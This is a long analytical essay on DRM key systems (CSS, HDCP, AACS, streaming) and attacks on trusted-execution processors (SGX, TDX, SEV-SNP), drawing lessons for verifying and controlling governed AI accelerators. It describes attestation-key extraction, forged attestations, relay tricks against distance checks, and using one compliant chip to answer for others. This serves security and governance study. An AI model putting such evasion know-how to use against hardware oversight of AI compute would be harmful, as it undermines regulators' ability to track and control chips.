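### A broken lock as a condition of the licence

In a comment under Felten's 2006 post, a reader, apparently the copyright lawyer Fred von Lohmann, argued that content owners knowingly used weak systems because US law protected weak and strong ones alike. Anyone who wanted to build a compatible player had to ask for keys, and the owners could attach conditions. The reader noted that CSS was thoroughly broken but that its licence still kept manufacturers from selling a device that could legally copy a protected DVD to a hard drive.

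The record largely supports this. Hoy testified that the studios had demanded technology that manufacturers "would be legally required" to observe. In its August 2000 decision in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the New York court wrote in a section heading that CSS "Effectively Controls Access to Copyrighted Works", even though the player keys had been public for months. Intel took a similar position ten years later, when its spokesman told Dark Reading that the company expected HDCP to continue as before and would use its legal options against unauthorised devices.

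The argument explains why owners kept a broken system better than it explains why they built a weak one. A strong cipher would have given them the same legal rights and kept the keys secret. The music companies' refusal to use CSS suggests that customers who still had a choice wanted real security, although Hoy was seeking an injunction and had reason to stress the damage.

A broken key system could serve a similar legal purpose for governed accelerators among companies that operate openly. A regulator could require chip makers to include the mechanism and forbid resellers and cloud providers from disabling it. Like HDCP's licensees, these companies have assets to lose and customers who might ask questions. Even a weak mechanism might help make them keep records or follow a licensing rule, because tampering with it would be hard to explain as an accident.

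Intel could threaten to sue over an unauthorised HDCP device that appeared on the market, but a chip smuggler doesn't need to put a device on the market. The smuggler in the Malaysian case had reportedly already used a shell company and deceived inspectors, so another law against tampering probably wouldn't have deterred him. A foreign government that wants the chips has even less to fear from a US court. Dark Reading noted a similar limit for HDCP, writing that unauthorised devices were unlikely to be sold lawfully in the United States but that countries such as China enforced intellectual property laws less vigorously.

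Legal action is also slow to remove a secret that has already spread. The film industry's trade association sent demands to 66 websites and internet providers over CSS, and Hoy reports that about 25 complied voluntarily. Even if all 66 had complied, people would still have had the copies they had downloaded. A state that extracted a global chip key would have no reason to post it, so the authority might not know that the key had been extracted.

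A leaked key also weakens the legal case. Zulauf, an engineer at a licensed company, raised this problem in an email, *Are CSS licensees still under confidentiality restrictions?* (2001), after he found his employer's key on a public list. The company was liable for losses from the use of its key, but a hacker might have picked that key from the list at random, so its appearance in a pirate program no longer showed which company had been careless. Likewise, if every accelerator signed its location reports with one global key and that key leaked, a report would no longer be evidence of where a chip was.

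Chips also need protection for longer than films do. Independent Security Evaluators argue that piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release, so even a short delay is worth paying for. An accelerator stays useful for years. CSS lasted three years. HDCP's master key was published after nine, but someone could have used it privately for years before that. A control aimed at smugglers or states would therefore have to actually remain secure, whatever legal purpose it also served.

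| | CSS on DVDs | HDCP 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the devices shared | About 400 player keys, assigned by licensee; each disc accepted all those in use | One master secret, from which the licensing body computed every device key |
| What the first extraction gave | Xing's key opened every disc that carried its entry; the weak cipher then exposed the other player keys | One device key exposed one device; about forty suitable keys, or the master secret itself, exposed all |
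| Time in use before the break | Three years from first licensing | Nearly nine years from the published warning to the posting of the master key |
| Possible recovery | Drop Xing's key from new discs; no remedy for old discs, or for new ones once all player keys were public | None within HDCP 1, because anyone could replace a revoked key with a new valid one |

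## The record of per-device keys with renewal in AACS, HDCP 2 and streaming

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts films on Blu-ray discs, and also encrypted them on HD DVD, Blu-ray's short-lived rival. Its designers used 128-bit keys and a standard cipher, which ruled out the key searches that had broken CSS. They also expected some players to leak their keys and planned how to shut those players out. HDCP 2 and the main streaming systems likewise give devices their own keys and let the operator withdraw them. How well this protection worked depended on how long a withdrawal took and which secrets the devices still shared.

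### How a new disc shuts out an old key

AACS excludes players by the subset-difference method of Naor and colleagues. A player holds a few hundred secret device keys, from which it can compute a few billion processing keys. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, calls the disc's header a Media Key Block. This header holds copies of a single media key, encrypted under different processing keys. The player decrypts one copy and combines the media key with an identifier stored on the disc to get the key to the film.

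To revoke a player, AACS LA issues a new header that the player cannot decrypt, and studios put it on the discs they press from then on. The leaked keys still decrypt older discs. Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?* (2006) pointed out that keeping a cracked player offline would not prevent its revocation, because the new header comes on the disc.

AACS has a second kind of revocation, which works only if the device enforces it. On a PC, the disc drive checks the playing program's certificate against a list of revoked ones before it releases the disc's identifier. In April 2007 hackers altered the firmware of an HD DVD drive sold for the Xbox 360 console. According to reader comments on CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), the altered drive released the identifier without any check. It could not defeat the new headers, though, because changing the firmware doesn't give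 a player a key it lacks. Designers of governed chips can likewise either withhold something the chip needs, such as a licence, or send the chip a revocation list and rely on the chip to enforce it.

### One set of keys in every copy of a program

AACS has room for about two billion separate sets of device keys, enough for every player on the market to have its own. But copies of a software player generally shared one set, because a company that sells a program gives every customer the same file, including any keys in it. Keys designed for a single device then become a batch key for everyone who bought that version.

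The licence allowed manufacturers to use "Shared Device Keys" on condition that the product could receive periodic updates and replaced its keys before they expired, according to a clause in the contract library Law Insider. Like PC software, Sony's PlayStation 3 needed regular renewal. It required a new AACS key every 12 to 18 months, which it received in a system update, according to the manual page *Renewing the AACS encryption key*.

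Renewal limits how long a shared key stays useful, but it doesn't reduce the number of devices that one extraction affects. When AACS LA revoked the keys of compromised software players in 2007, everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD had to update, even if they had never copied a film. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, quoted a blog post complaining about this at the time.

### The processing key that opened every disc

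The first hackers to defeat AACS published title keys, each of which opened one film. In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key taken from a software player. CITP reported that the key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale.

Arnezami's key could have been much less useful. CITP's *AACS*, a post on the lack of tracing, explained that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and that each player could compute exactly one of them. Only about 0.2% of all possible players could therefore compute Arnezami's key. It opened every disc because every disc had an entry for those players, much as DVDs had carried an entry for Xing's key.

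The 512 keys come from the way AACS LA divides up the players. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined the headers of newer discs for *SoK*, their 2022 survey of attacks on a security feature of Intel processors. They found one revoked place in every 2²² (about 4.2 million) and concluded that these were not real players. The dummy revocations split one large tree into 512 smaller ones, so that AACS LA can revise one without changing the others. Together, the 512 trees can hold about 2.1 billion players. The subset-difference formula gives 254 labels per player for a tree of 4.2 million, including one for a tree with no revocations. No player needs that label because every tree has a dummy revocation, which leaves 253, the number of device keys the researchers found in a PC player.

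CITP argued that the studios could have used different sets of processing keys on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many keys to open all the discs, and AACS LA would have learned more from each one about which player he had. AACS also had a dedicated tracing feature, called sequence keys, but CITP had not seen any disc that used it and called this "a mystery".

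Readers offered several explanations. One objected that processing keys were meant for distributing keys, not for tracing leaks, so reusing them was sound. Another thought the studios were still getting their production systems to work and had kept to the simplest features. A third saw no point in tracing when everyone knew the keys came from two software players. The last two explanations seem plausible together. Either way, the operators did not use the system's ability to limit how much a processing key could unlock.

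### The spring of 2007

By late February hackers had also published the keys of a whole player. If AACS LA had revoked them at once, honest customers would have been unable to play new discs. It therefore decided to replace customers' keys before revoking the old ones, so that most people would have working keys by the time the new discs arrived. In April it announced that it was expiring the keys of the affected programs and told customers to get new ones through an online update.

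Issuing new keys is quick. CITP attributed the delay to the software that used them, which the makers had to restructure so that attackers could not simply repeat their earlier analysis. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. One reader thought the software could have been reworked easily and blamed the delay on coordinating studios, software makers and disc factories. The licence added further delay by entitling player makers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys.

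The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after those keys appeared. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. But on 17 May, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle the new discs. CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* concluded that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player earlier and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. AACS LA then had to start another ninety-day wait.

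CITP had guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from each new version of the software. If revocation then took ninety days, newly released discs would resist copying for about three weeks in every sixteen. Even those discs could be copied after the next extraction, since a new key decrypts everything already on sale. CITP thought that AACS LA would be nearly as well off leaving the leaked keys valid. That may be too harsh, because much of a film's piracy losses come in its first weeks. But SlySoft's method removed even the three weeks of protection, because an attacker with a reserve of keys can release one as soon as the last one stops working.

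A reserve of keys would help a chip smuggler much less than it helped SlySoft. One AACS key opened every disc, so SlySoft needed only one valid key at a time. If each chip has an independent key and the verifier notices duplicates, a smuggler with ten keys in reserve can use them for only ten chips.

AACS LA also had to find out which key SlySoft was using. A reader of CITP's post described a way to do this without reverse-engineering the program. AACS LA could make a test disc that only half of all players can decrypt, see whether the program opens it, and then halve the remaining candidates again. Nine test discs would identify one of 512 groups, and 31 would identify one of two billion players. Another reader suggested that, to defeat this test, an attacker who ran a decryption service instead of publishing the key could reject any header that did not match a disc on general sale.

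Leaked keys are easier to trace on newer discs. Van Schaik and colleagues found that AACS 2.1 gives groups of players different variants of the media key, so a leaked key can be traced to its group. AACS 2.1 allows about 65,000 variants, compared with about 1,000 in the original version.

The researchers also compared headers of different ages to see how often AACS LA had revoked players. Between versions 61 and 70 of the header, it revoked 45 keys, in nine ranges of four to six keys each. Three of those ranges were in PowerDVD's part of the tree. It revoked one range of 1,000 keys between versions 70 and 72, and none between 72 and 76. These counts don't measure how many keys had leaked without AACS LA's knowledge. AACS LA was evidently able to exclude a few players without affecting millions of others, which was impossible with CSS's batch keys. HDCP 1's list could also exclude single devices,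 but it became useless once attackers could forge new ones.

### PowerDVD and the computers nobody updated

AACS 2 protects 4K films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. In 2022 CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play them on a PC, and it relied on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which van Schaik and colleagues had surveyed. SGX runs a program in a part of the processor that even the operating system is not supposed to read. Each processor has its own attestation key, which it can use to sign a statement that a particular program is running inside SGX.

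This let CyberLink ship PowerDVD without AACS keys in the file that every customer installed. A new copy sent an attestation to CyberLink's server, which sent back AACS keys once Intel's attestation service had confirmed that the attestation came from a genuine processor. A company that sends its model weights only to attested AI chips would rely on the same arrangement.

Intel's service also reported whether the processor had the latest security fixes. The best rating meant that the machine had fixes for every known weakness, and the worst meant that it was out of date and open to a known attack. Ratings in between were for machines that needed a change of settings or extra precautions in the software. PowerDVD accepted machines with the worst rating.

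CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept computers without the fixes. Customers had to install the fixes by hand as updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, and a failed update can damage the computer. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' summary on SGX.Fail, called it impractical to require this of people who wanted to watch a film, especially since the need for SGX already ruled out many computers.

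The researchers used an unpatched computer whose processor was vulnerable to an attack published in 2018. With its attestation key, they could forge proof that a program was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the proof and sent them working AACS 2 keys. They then played an unmodified 4K disc in a free media player on a Linux computer without SGX. They judged that the AACS 2 protocol was well designed and failed here because it relied on SGX.

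The attestation key had a reach of one, since it let the attackers impersonate only one processor, but that was enough to obtain keys that opened the same discs as everyone else's. Updating millions of other customers' computers would have made no difference, because the attackers needed only one machine that the server would accept and that they could break.

Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups, give each group different AACS keys and use the tracing feature, so that AACS LA could quickly revoke the right key when a pirated copy appeared. The advice suggests that CyberLink was giving the same keys to many customers. CyberLink had also added a second layer of encryption when delivering the keys, but it used a key fixed in the program, and the researchers doubted that the extra layer achieved much.

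The researchers disclosed their findings to CyberLink before publication, but expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched machines. By then Intel had dropped SGX from its consumer PC processors, which left PowerDVD dependent on ageing hardware.

### How long a firmware fix takes to arrive

To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for Intel's fixes. For six well-known SGX weaknesses, they counted the days from public disclosure until a fix was available for each product. The median ranged from 25 days at HP, the fastest, to 125 at Lenovo, the slowest, with 52 days in the middle of the range.

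Delays were longer across all Intel updates of this kind, urgent or not. Manufacturers' median delays ranged from 37 days at HP and MSI to 329 days at Lenovo. These delays are counted from when an update first appeared in any manufacturer's BIOS, so they exclude any time before that. For comparison, the researchers cite a study in which 78.8% of publicly catalogued software flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

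These figures understate the real delays because they include only products that eventually received a fix, and they measure the time until the manufacturer posted it, not until customers installed it. The researchers could not measure installation remotely, but suspected that many computers never got the updates.

The verifier can also be slow to act. On 9 August 2022 researchers disclosed a flaw that exposed attestation keys on some newer Intel processors. Intel's attestation service kept reporting unpatched machines as trusted to give everyone time to update, and Intel planned to stop this only by 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their results, Intel moved the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, still 112 days after the disclosure, and to January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. Waiting avoids locking out honest owners who have no fix to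 install, but it also lets attackers use a published method on machines that still pass attestation.

This delay left Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions, badly exposed. Each computer that joined had to pass its own SGX attestation, but all of them then received the same master secret, so compromising one computer could expose it. The researchers bought a vulnerable server, joined the network and recovered the secret, which could decrypt every transaction since the network had started. Secret Network stopped admitting new computers within days of the warning, and its developers estimated that 4% of those already registered might have been vulnerable. The developers planned to replace the secret to protect future transactions, but they could not protect the old ones, which were already on a public ledger where anyone with the old secret could decrypt them.

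Van Schaik and colleagues also found that Intel had not designed SGX to revoke large numbers of processors one by one. To protect owners' privacy, an SGX signature proves that it comes from a genuine processor in a large group without revealing which one. When Intel revokes a signature, every processor in the group must prove in each later attestation that the signature was not its own. Each revoked signature adds about 5 milliseconds to an attestation, so 720,000 of them would make it take an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could cause this for about $36 million by buying cheap processors at $50 each. Revocation is much simpler if the verifier may identify the device, as it would have to for a chip that must account for its location.

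### HDCP 2's certificates and its shared constant

HDCP 2 replaced its predecessor's linked keys with standard public-key cryptography. Each receiver, such as a television, has its own RSA key pair and a certificate, signed by the licensing body, that contains its public key and serial number. The transmitter, such as a player, verifies the signature and checks the certificate against a revocation list. It then picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only that receiver can read it. An attacker who extracts the keys of forty televisions compromises only those forty, and can't use them to create a new key that passes the check, because the licensing body would have to sign it.

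HDCP 2 kept one shared secret, a 128-bit constant called lc128, which every licensed device combines with the session key before encrypting or decrypting the picture. Someone who learns the constant still can't watch other people's video, because each session also has a random key that is sent encrypted to one receiver. The constant probably serves mainly to keep out unlicensed manufacturers, since the protocol does not require a transmitter to identify itself. The licensing body would struggle to replace the constant in televisions already sold, but if it leaked, the receivers' own keys would still protect the video. A designer who puts a shared secret in every chip should make sure that the system would also stay secure if that secret leaked.

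In 2012 a cryptographer found two flaws in HDCP 2.1 that did not come from sharing secrets across devices. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* explained that receivers let transmitters store an encrypted copy of their common secret for later sessions. The encryption was faulty, and an attacker posing as a transmitter could get the receiver to reveal the secret from an earlier session. This could expose recorded video and let the attacker take part in later sessions. Another researcher confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone. The attack did not require the receiver's private key, so giving each receiver a different key did not prevent it.

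The second flaw was in a test of distance, and it is directly relevant to plans to locate AI chips by timing their replies. An HDCP 2 receiver has to answer a challenge within 7 milliseconds, in which light can travel about 1,050 kilometres and back. That limit should have prevented anyone from relaying films from New York to China. But the designers had added a second version of the test for slow devices, which let the receiver work out its answer before the clock started. An attacker between the two devices might make the transmitter run the slow version while the receiver ran the normal one. The distant receiver would then send its full answer early, and the attacker could hold it near the transmitter and deliver it once the clock started.

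The licensing body published version 2.2 within about three weeks, with changes that appeared to fix both problems, "at least in new devices". Televisions already in people's homes needed an update, which their manufacturer might not provide. A location check for AI chips should therefore have a single version, in which the clock starts when the chip first receives the challenge. The chip should also sign the details of the exchange so that nobody in between can alter them.

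### Streaming and the next licence request

Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady protect most commercial streaming video. The video arrives encrypted, and a device has to request the key from a licence server. The server can therefore grant or refuse the key to that device on each request, which is not possible with a disc.

A Widevine device typically leaves the factory with its own device number and secret key. It uses these to obtain a certificate and a private key online, and signs its licence requests with that private key. A PlayReady device presents a chain of certificates that leads from the device through its model and manufacturer to Microsoft. Both systems also grade devices by how well they protect keys. Widevine's L1 is for devices that handle keys and video in protected hardware, and L3 is for those that rely on software. PlayReady makes a similar distinction between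 SL3000 and SL2000.

If the server recognises a revoked certificate, it can refuse to send a key. Alternatively, it can treat the device as less secure and send only the key for a lower resolution, as many services do for all software players. Services can limit resolution this way because they can encrypt each resolution with a different key.

Batch keys have survived in streaming too. PlayReady lets a manufacturer put the same private key in every unit of a model, and each unit then uses it to certify its own new key. Anyone who extracts the model's key can create any number of apparently genuine devices. Revoking them individually would be as futile as revoking forged HDCP 1 devices, so the operator would have to revoke the whole model, including the units of customers who had done nothing wrong.

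In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) tested how streaming services treated a discontinued Android phone, the Nexus 5, whose Widevine credentials the researchers had recovered. Some services refused the phone, but several well-known ones still served it. The researchers obtained unprotected films from those services, though at less than high-definition quality because the phone had only software protection. The services that accepted the phone had made much the same choice as CyberLink, but the lower resolution limited what they lost.

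Online licensing has two advantages over discs, the first of which is speed. Suppose a device's key leaks on 1 March and the operator finds out on 1 April. AACS LA would have to give ninety days' notice and then wait for factories to produce new discs, so the first protected discs would reach shops in July. A streaming service could refuse the device on 1 April, or when its current licence ran out. Neither could prevent misuse of the key during March. With revocation as fast as streaming's, most of the remaining exposure comes from the time it takes to notice the leak.

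The other advantage is that the operator can use milder measures than shutting a device out. A service will hesitate to refuse a million paying customers, as CyberLink did, but it has much less reason to hesitate if it can lower the resolution until they update. For a governed accelerator, the equivalent might be a shorter licence or a cap on how many chips may work together, until the owner installs new firmware.

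A server gives an authority lasting control only if devices must keep returning to it for permission. PowerDVD had a server, but it sent out keys that worked offline on every disc the player was entitled to open. CyberLink then had no further control over their use, and revocation had to wait for new discs, as with any AACS revocation. A streaming server, by contrast, gives permission for one film at a time. An authority that sent each chip a permanent unlocking key over the internet would be in CyberLink's position. If it issued week-long licences instead, a refusal to renew would take effect within a week.

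A faster or milder response cannot recover a film that somebody has already decrypted. As on disc, one content key usually opens every viewer's copy, so the service can protect only what it has not yet released. Refusing chips their next licence does stop them from computing, but it does not stop anyone from using a model those chips have already trained.

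## What laboratories found in processors with per-device keys

PowerDVD lost its AACS keys through one processor with a known, unpatched flaw. Current server processors use much the same arrangement. Each processor has its own secrets, and the maker certifies the keys derived from them. Cloud companies rent out these processors to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. Intel's server version of SGX protects a single program. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. With all three, the customer checks an attestation before sending any data.

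These processors aren't governed accelerators, but researchers have often attacked them with physical access to the machine, the same access a smuggler would have to an AI chip.

### Attestation keys for less than $1,000

On 30 September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that recovered attestation keys from Intel servers with third-generation Xeon processors and DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack required physical access to the server and equipment that anyone could build from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. With an extracted key, the researchers could forge SGX attestations that Intel's verification software accepted. An engineer at Ritual, a company whose network relies on such processors, wrote in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that extraction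 took under 45 minutes.

Four weeks later, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment also cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated such a set-up at about $170,000. The Ritual engineer says extraction takes about 15 minutes. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

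Each of these Intel servers has its own certification key, for which Intel issues a certificate. The server uses this key to certify the keys that sign its attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted a server's certification key, used it to certify signing keys of their own, and could then use any computer to sign any statement they liked. One of their forged attestations described the machine with nonsensical values and still received Intel's highest rating, UpToDate.

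CyberLink could have blocked the attack on PowerDVD by refusing unpatched machines. The machines in *TEE.fail* were fully patched, so even a verifier that required every update would have accepted them.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, with AMD's newest defence against this family of attacks switched on. They did not claim to have AMD's attestation keys, although a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk says they extracted those too. The difference probably comes from where each company keeps the attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold it in main memory, where this attack can reach it. AMD signs attestations in a small separate processor on the same chip. Designers of governed accelerators could likewise keep the signing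 key out of any memory that the owner can reach from outside the chip.

### One key on any number of machines

Each of these extractions exposes only one processor's key, but that key is enough to deceive a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor. With m extracted keys, an attacker can pass off m × c machines as genuine, where c is the number of devices the verifier allows per identity. If the verifier recognises each identity and admits it only once, c is 1, so five stolen keys get five machines past it. One stolen key can get any number of machines past a verifier that ignores identities, because c then has no limit.

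The verifier could set such a limit for current Intel servers because their certificates contain a number unique to each processor, unlike the older SGX signatures, which hid each processor in a large group. The standard check confirms that the certificate is valid but doesn't establish whether the processor is one the verifier expected, or who has it. WireTap therefore recommends that networks require some further permission in addition to a valid attestation.

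Chuang and colleagues also tested AI work using Dstack, a software kit from Phala Network. Dstack runs programs inside TDX, including programs that use Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do the AI computing. A customer who wants the whole job protected needs to verify both the Intel processor and the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, with no protection, and still passed Nvidia's attestation check.

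They had not extracted any key from an Nvidia chip. The GPU's statement was authentic, but it described a GPU in another machine. An operator of governed accelerators could similarly use one compliant chip to answer every enquiry while other chips do the unreported work. Independent keys don't prevent this, however well the chips protect them, unless the verifier can tie the answer to the chip doing the computing.

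The third test was of BuilderNet, a system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Using a copy that was not in live use, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The users had accepted TDX attestation so that they would not have to trust the operator.

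### One seed behind every node's own key

Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, uses per-device keys to protect a global secret. Every node (a computer in the network) holds the same master key, called the seed, because all nodes have to read the same encrypted transactions. The two 2025 studies obtained the seed in different ways. The WireTap researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them the seed. Chuang and colleagues instead extracted a private key that one node used inside its protected program, which let them obtain the seed. Better protection for attestation keys would have stopped only the WireTap attack.

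A shared seed also gets less safe as the network grows, because every operator is someone who can leak it. If each operator has an independent 1% chance of extracting the seed from his own node, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in a network of 10 nodes and 63% in a network of 100. The Ritual engineer contrasts this with checking results by having several operators run the same calculation. Adding operators makes that check stronger, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer.

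Secret Network responded to WireTap by calling it "an Intel SGX vulnerability" rather than a flaw of its own, and assured users that their data and funds were safe. *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability* again told users that they didn't need to do anything. Intel's processor had failed to keep its secret, but Secret Network's own design meant that the failure of one processor put everybody's transactions at risk. The network could instead divide the seed so that no single node holds all of it, though the Ritual engineer warns that such methods are slower and use more bandwidth.

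A governed accelerator needs a common secret less than Secret's nodes do, because each of its reports and licences concerns only one chip. If a designer still adds a common secret, such as a single firmware decryption key for all chips, per-device attestation keys will protect it no better than they protected Secret's seed.

### What the chipmakers promise about physical attacks

In its announcement, Intel kept its position that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fixes. In its guidance on encrypted memory, Intel tells customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and suggests that owners prove which machines they control.

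Companies that use or sell the technology have not always passed on that warning. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) contrasts the chipmakers' exclusions with claims by companies including Meta, Cloudflare and Nvidia. Meta described protection against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware", and Cloudflare relied on AMD's memory encryption to protect data on stolen servers. The *TEE.fail* test suggests that Nvidia's attestation, at least as Dstack used it, is only as trustworthy as the server around the GPU.

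The exclusion is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, because an intruder would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks at a Google data centre to attach anything to a server. A regulator of AI chips can't rely on the same exclusion, because the adversary may own the hardware.

Existing servers will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes the processor's lowest-level instructions, could not alter how these processors encrypt memory. The consumer version of SGX had resisted this kind of attack with a stronger method, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, so Intel gave up that protection to cover up to a terabyte. In September 2026, Sakurai considered waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic and proposed checking which organisation holds the machine instead.

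### AMD's root seed in 2026

AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that keys stolen through old firmware would be useless after an update. Every processor has its own root seed. At start-up, permanent code in the chip runs the seed through a one-way function, using more rounds for older firmware, and gives the firmware only the result. In simplified form, with version numbers up to 255, version 10 gets the seed after 245 rounds and version 11 after 244. Anyone who steals the secret for version 11 can compute the one for version 10 by applying one more round, but nobody can compute the secret for version 11 from the one for version 10.

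AMD can therefore renew every chip's attestation key by issuing new firmware. This design is also attractive for governed accelerators because it combines per-device keys with renewal and needs no new secret from the factory. It fails if someone gets a chip's root seed, because they can then derive that chip's keys for every firmware version.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had not yet released. Earlier researchers had extracted such seeds by physical means, but Shen and Qin used software alone. The attack requires full control of the server and the ability to rewrite its stored firmware. The people who run a data centre have both without opening the machine.

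AMD acknowledged the flaw that the attack starts from and published a security brief about it. On the extraction of the seed, AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary, since the attack depends on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That reason is weak because AMD's 2021 fix for the older vulnerability doesn't stop an attacker who has the root seed. The fix raised the firmware version so that secrets taken through old firmware would not match the new keys, but the attacker can compute those keys from the seed.

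The flaw is in permanent code, so AMD can't remove it from processors it has already sold. Shen and Qin found a check in the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs that blocks the first step of their extraction. The extraction applies to Milan, and they did not demonstrate it on later generations.

Milan processors have per-device seeds, but their permanent code also contains a shared key that protects the encrypted firmware. The key is symmetric, so anyone who extracts it from one processor can both read protected data and produce data that all the others will accept. The key doesn't reveal any processor's root seed, but it gives an attacker a way to run his own code on every machine, which he needs to do before he can extract the seed from each one.

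### Other secrets shared beneath per-device keys

Intel had a similar arrangement in its chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of a computer. In March 2020 the security firm Positive Technologies reported a flaw in the chipsets' permanent start-up code. Each computer had its own chipset key, used among other things to prove its identity. The chipset stored that key encrypted under a hardware key shared by an entire generation of chipsets.

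Positive Technologies had not extracted the common hardware key but expected somebody to do so. It warned that attackers would then forge hardware identities and decrypt hard disks. Intel couldn't correct the permanent code in chipsets already sold, though its newest generation at the time did not have the flaw. The report showed that a common key existed and that the code protecting it was faulty, but it did not demonstrate a break of every computer in the generation.

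In a similar case, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the same firm, announced on 26 August 2024 that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor with SGX. According to Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, one key supports attestation and the other supports sealing, which encrypts stored data so that only the same processor can read it. Every processor with SGX has its own pair of these keys.

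Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines without the latest fixes, on which the manufacturer's recommended write protection was not properly set up. They had used vulnerabilities dating back as far as 2017 that Intel had already addressed. Mithril Security called the impact minimal because the affected processors were no longer supported. Both replies are more reassuring for cloud customers than for a chip authority, because a smuggler could leave fixes uninstalled and keep using a chip after its maker stopped supporting it.

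Accounts of the 2024 claim also described a global wrapping key, shared by all processors of one design, that encrypts the individual secrets stored in each chip's fuses. If those accounts are right, an attacker needs both the wrapping key and a processor's own encrypted values to learn that processor's secret.

The damage from a leaked wrapping key therefore depends on where the encrypted values are stored. If they are only in the fuses, an attacker with the key still has to extract them from each chip individually. If the factory also keeps a file of the encrypted values, anyone with the file and the wrapping key can decrypt every secret in the product line.

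The makers may hold such files. Sakurai writes that the vendor has to issue a certificate for each processor's attestation key, so it knows either the key or the secret used to derive it. The Ritual engineer thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that a government could order them to hand them over, though he calls this part of his argument speculative. A chip that generates its own key pair avoids the problem.

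AMD's microcode check could be defeated without extracting any secret from the processor. AMD's processors accept a microcode update only if it has a valid signature from AMD. The signature covers a short fingerprint of the update, so the check is sound only if nobody can make a different update with the same fingerprint. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD had computed the fingerprint with an unsuitable function. According to Unmitigated Risk, this meant an attacker could load malicious microcode on machines that relied on SEV-SNP.

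The function AMD had chosen resists forgery only while its key is secret. Google's researchers reported in March 2025 that AMD had relied on the same key in several generations of processors, from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4, and that the key was an example printed in a NIST publication.

An attacker needed administrator control of the machine to use the flaw, which did not reveal AMD's private signing key or the root seed of any processor. But Shen and Qin describe it as a complete subversion of the trust that SEV-SNP places in microcode. AMD issued updates with higher version numbers, which let a verifier tell repaired machines from others. AMD had created a shared secret for a task that a standard hash function could have done without any key.

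| Finding | What researchers obtained or reported | What the machines had in common | What it did not expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and *TEE.fail* on Intel (2025) | Attestation keys of individual servers | A weakness in memory encryption | The keys of other servers |
| *TEE.fail* on AMD (2025) | Signing keys of a program in a protected virtual machine | A weakness in memory encryption | AMD's attestation keys |
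| EPYC Milan (2026) | Root seeds of individual processors | One firmware key and a flaw in permanent code | The seeds of processors not yet attacked |
| Intel chipsets (2020) | A flaw that endangered a common hardware key | One hardware key per chipset generation | The hardware key itself, which the firm had not extracted |
| Intel fuse secrets (2024) | Two root keys from an older processor | Reportedly, one wrapping key per design | The root keys of other processors |
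| AMD microcode (2025) | The ability to load unauthorised microcode | One published example key | AMD's signing key and the root seeds |

### Three causes of fleet-wide failure

An attacker can defeat a whole fleet because the chips share a secret, because they share a flaw, or because the verifier can't tell a chip from a copy of it. Giving each chip an independent key removes only the shared secret.

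The other causes matter because they affect how much an attacker must spend. Let F be the cost of developing an attack and c the cost of carrying it out on one chip. If N chips share a secret, the attacker pays F + c to compromise all of them. If the chips have independent keys but a common flaw, he pays F + Nc, provided the verifier admits each identity only once. If the verifier ignores identities, he again pays only F + c.

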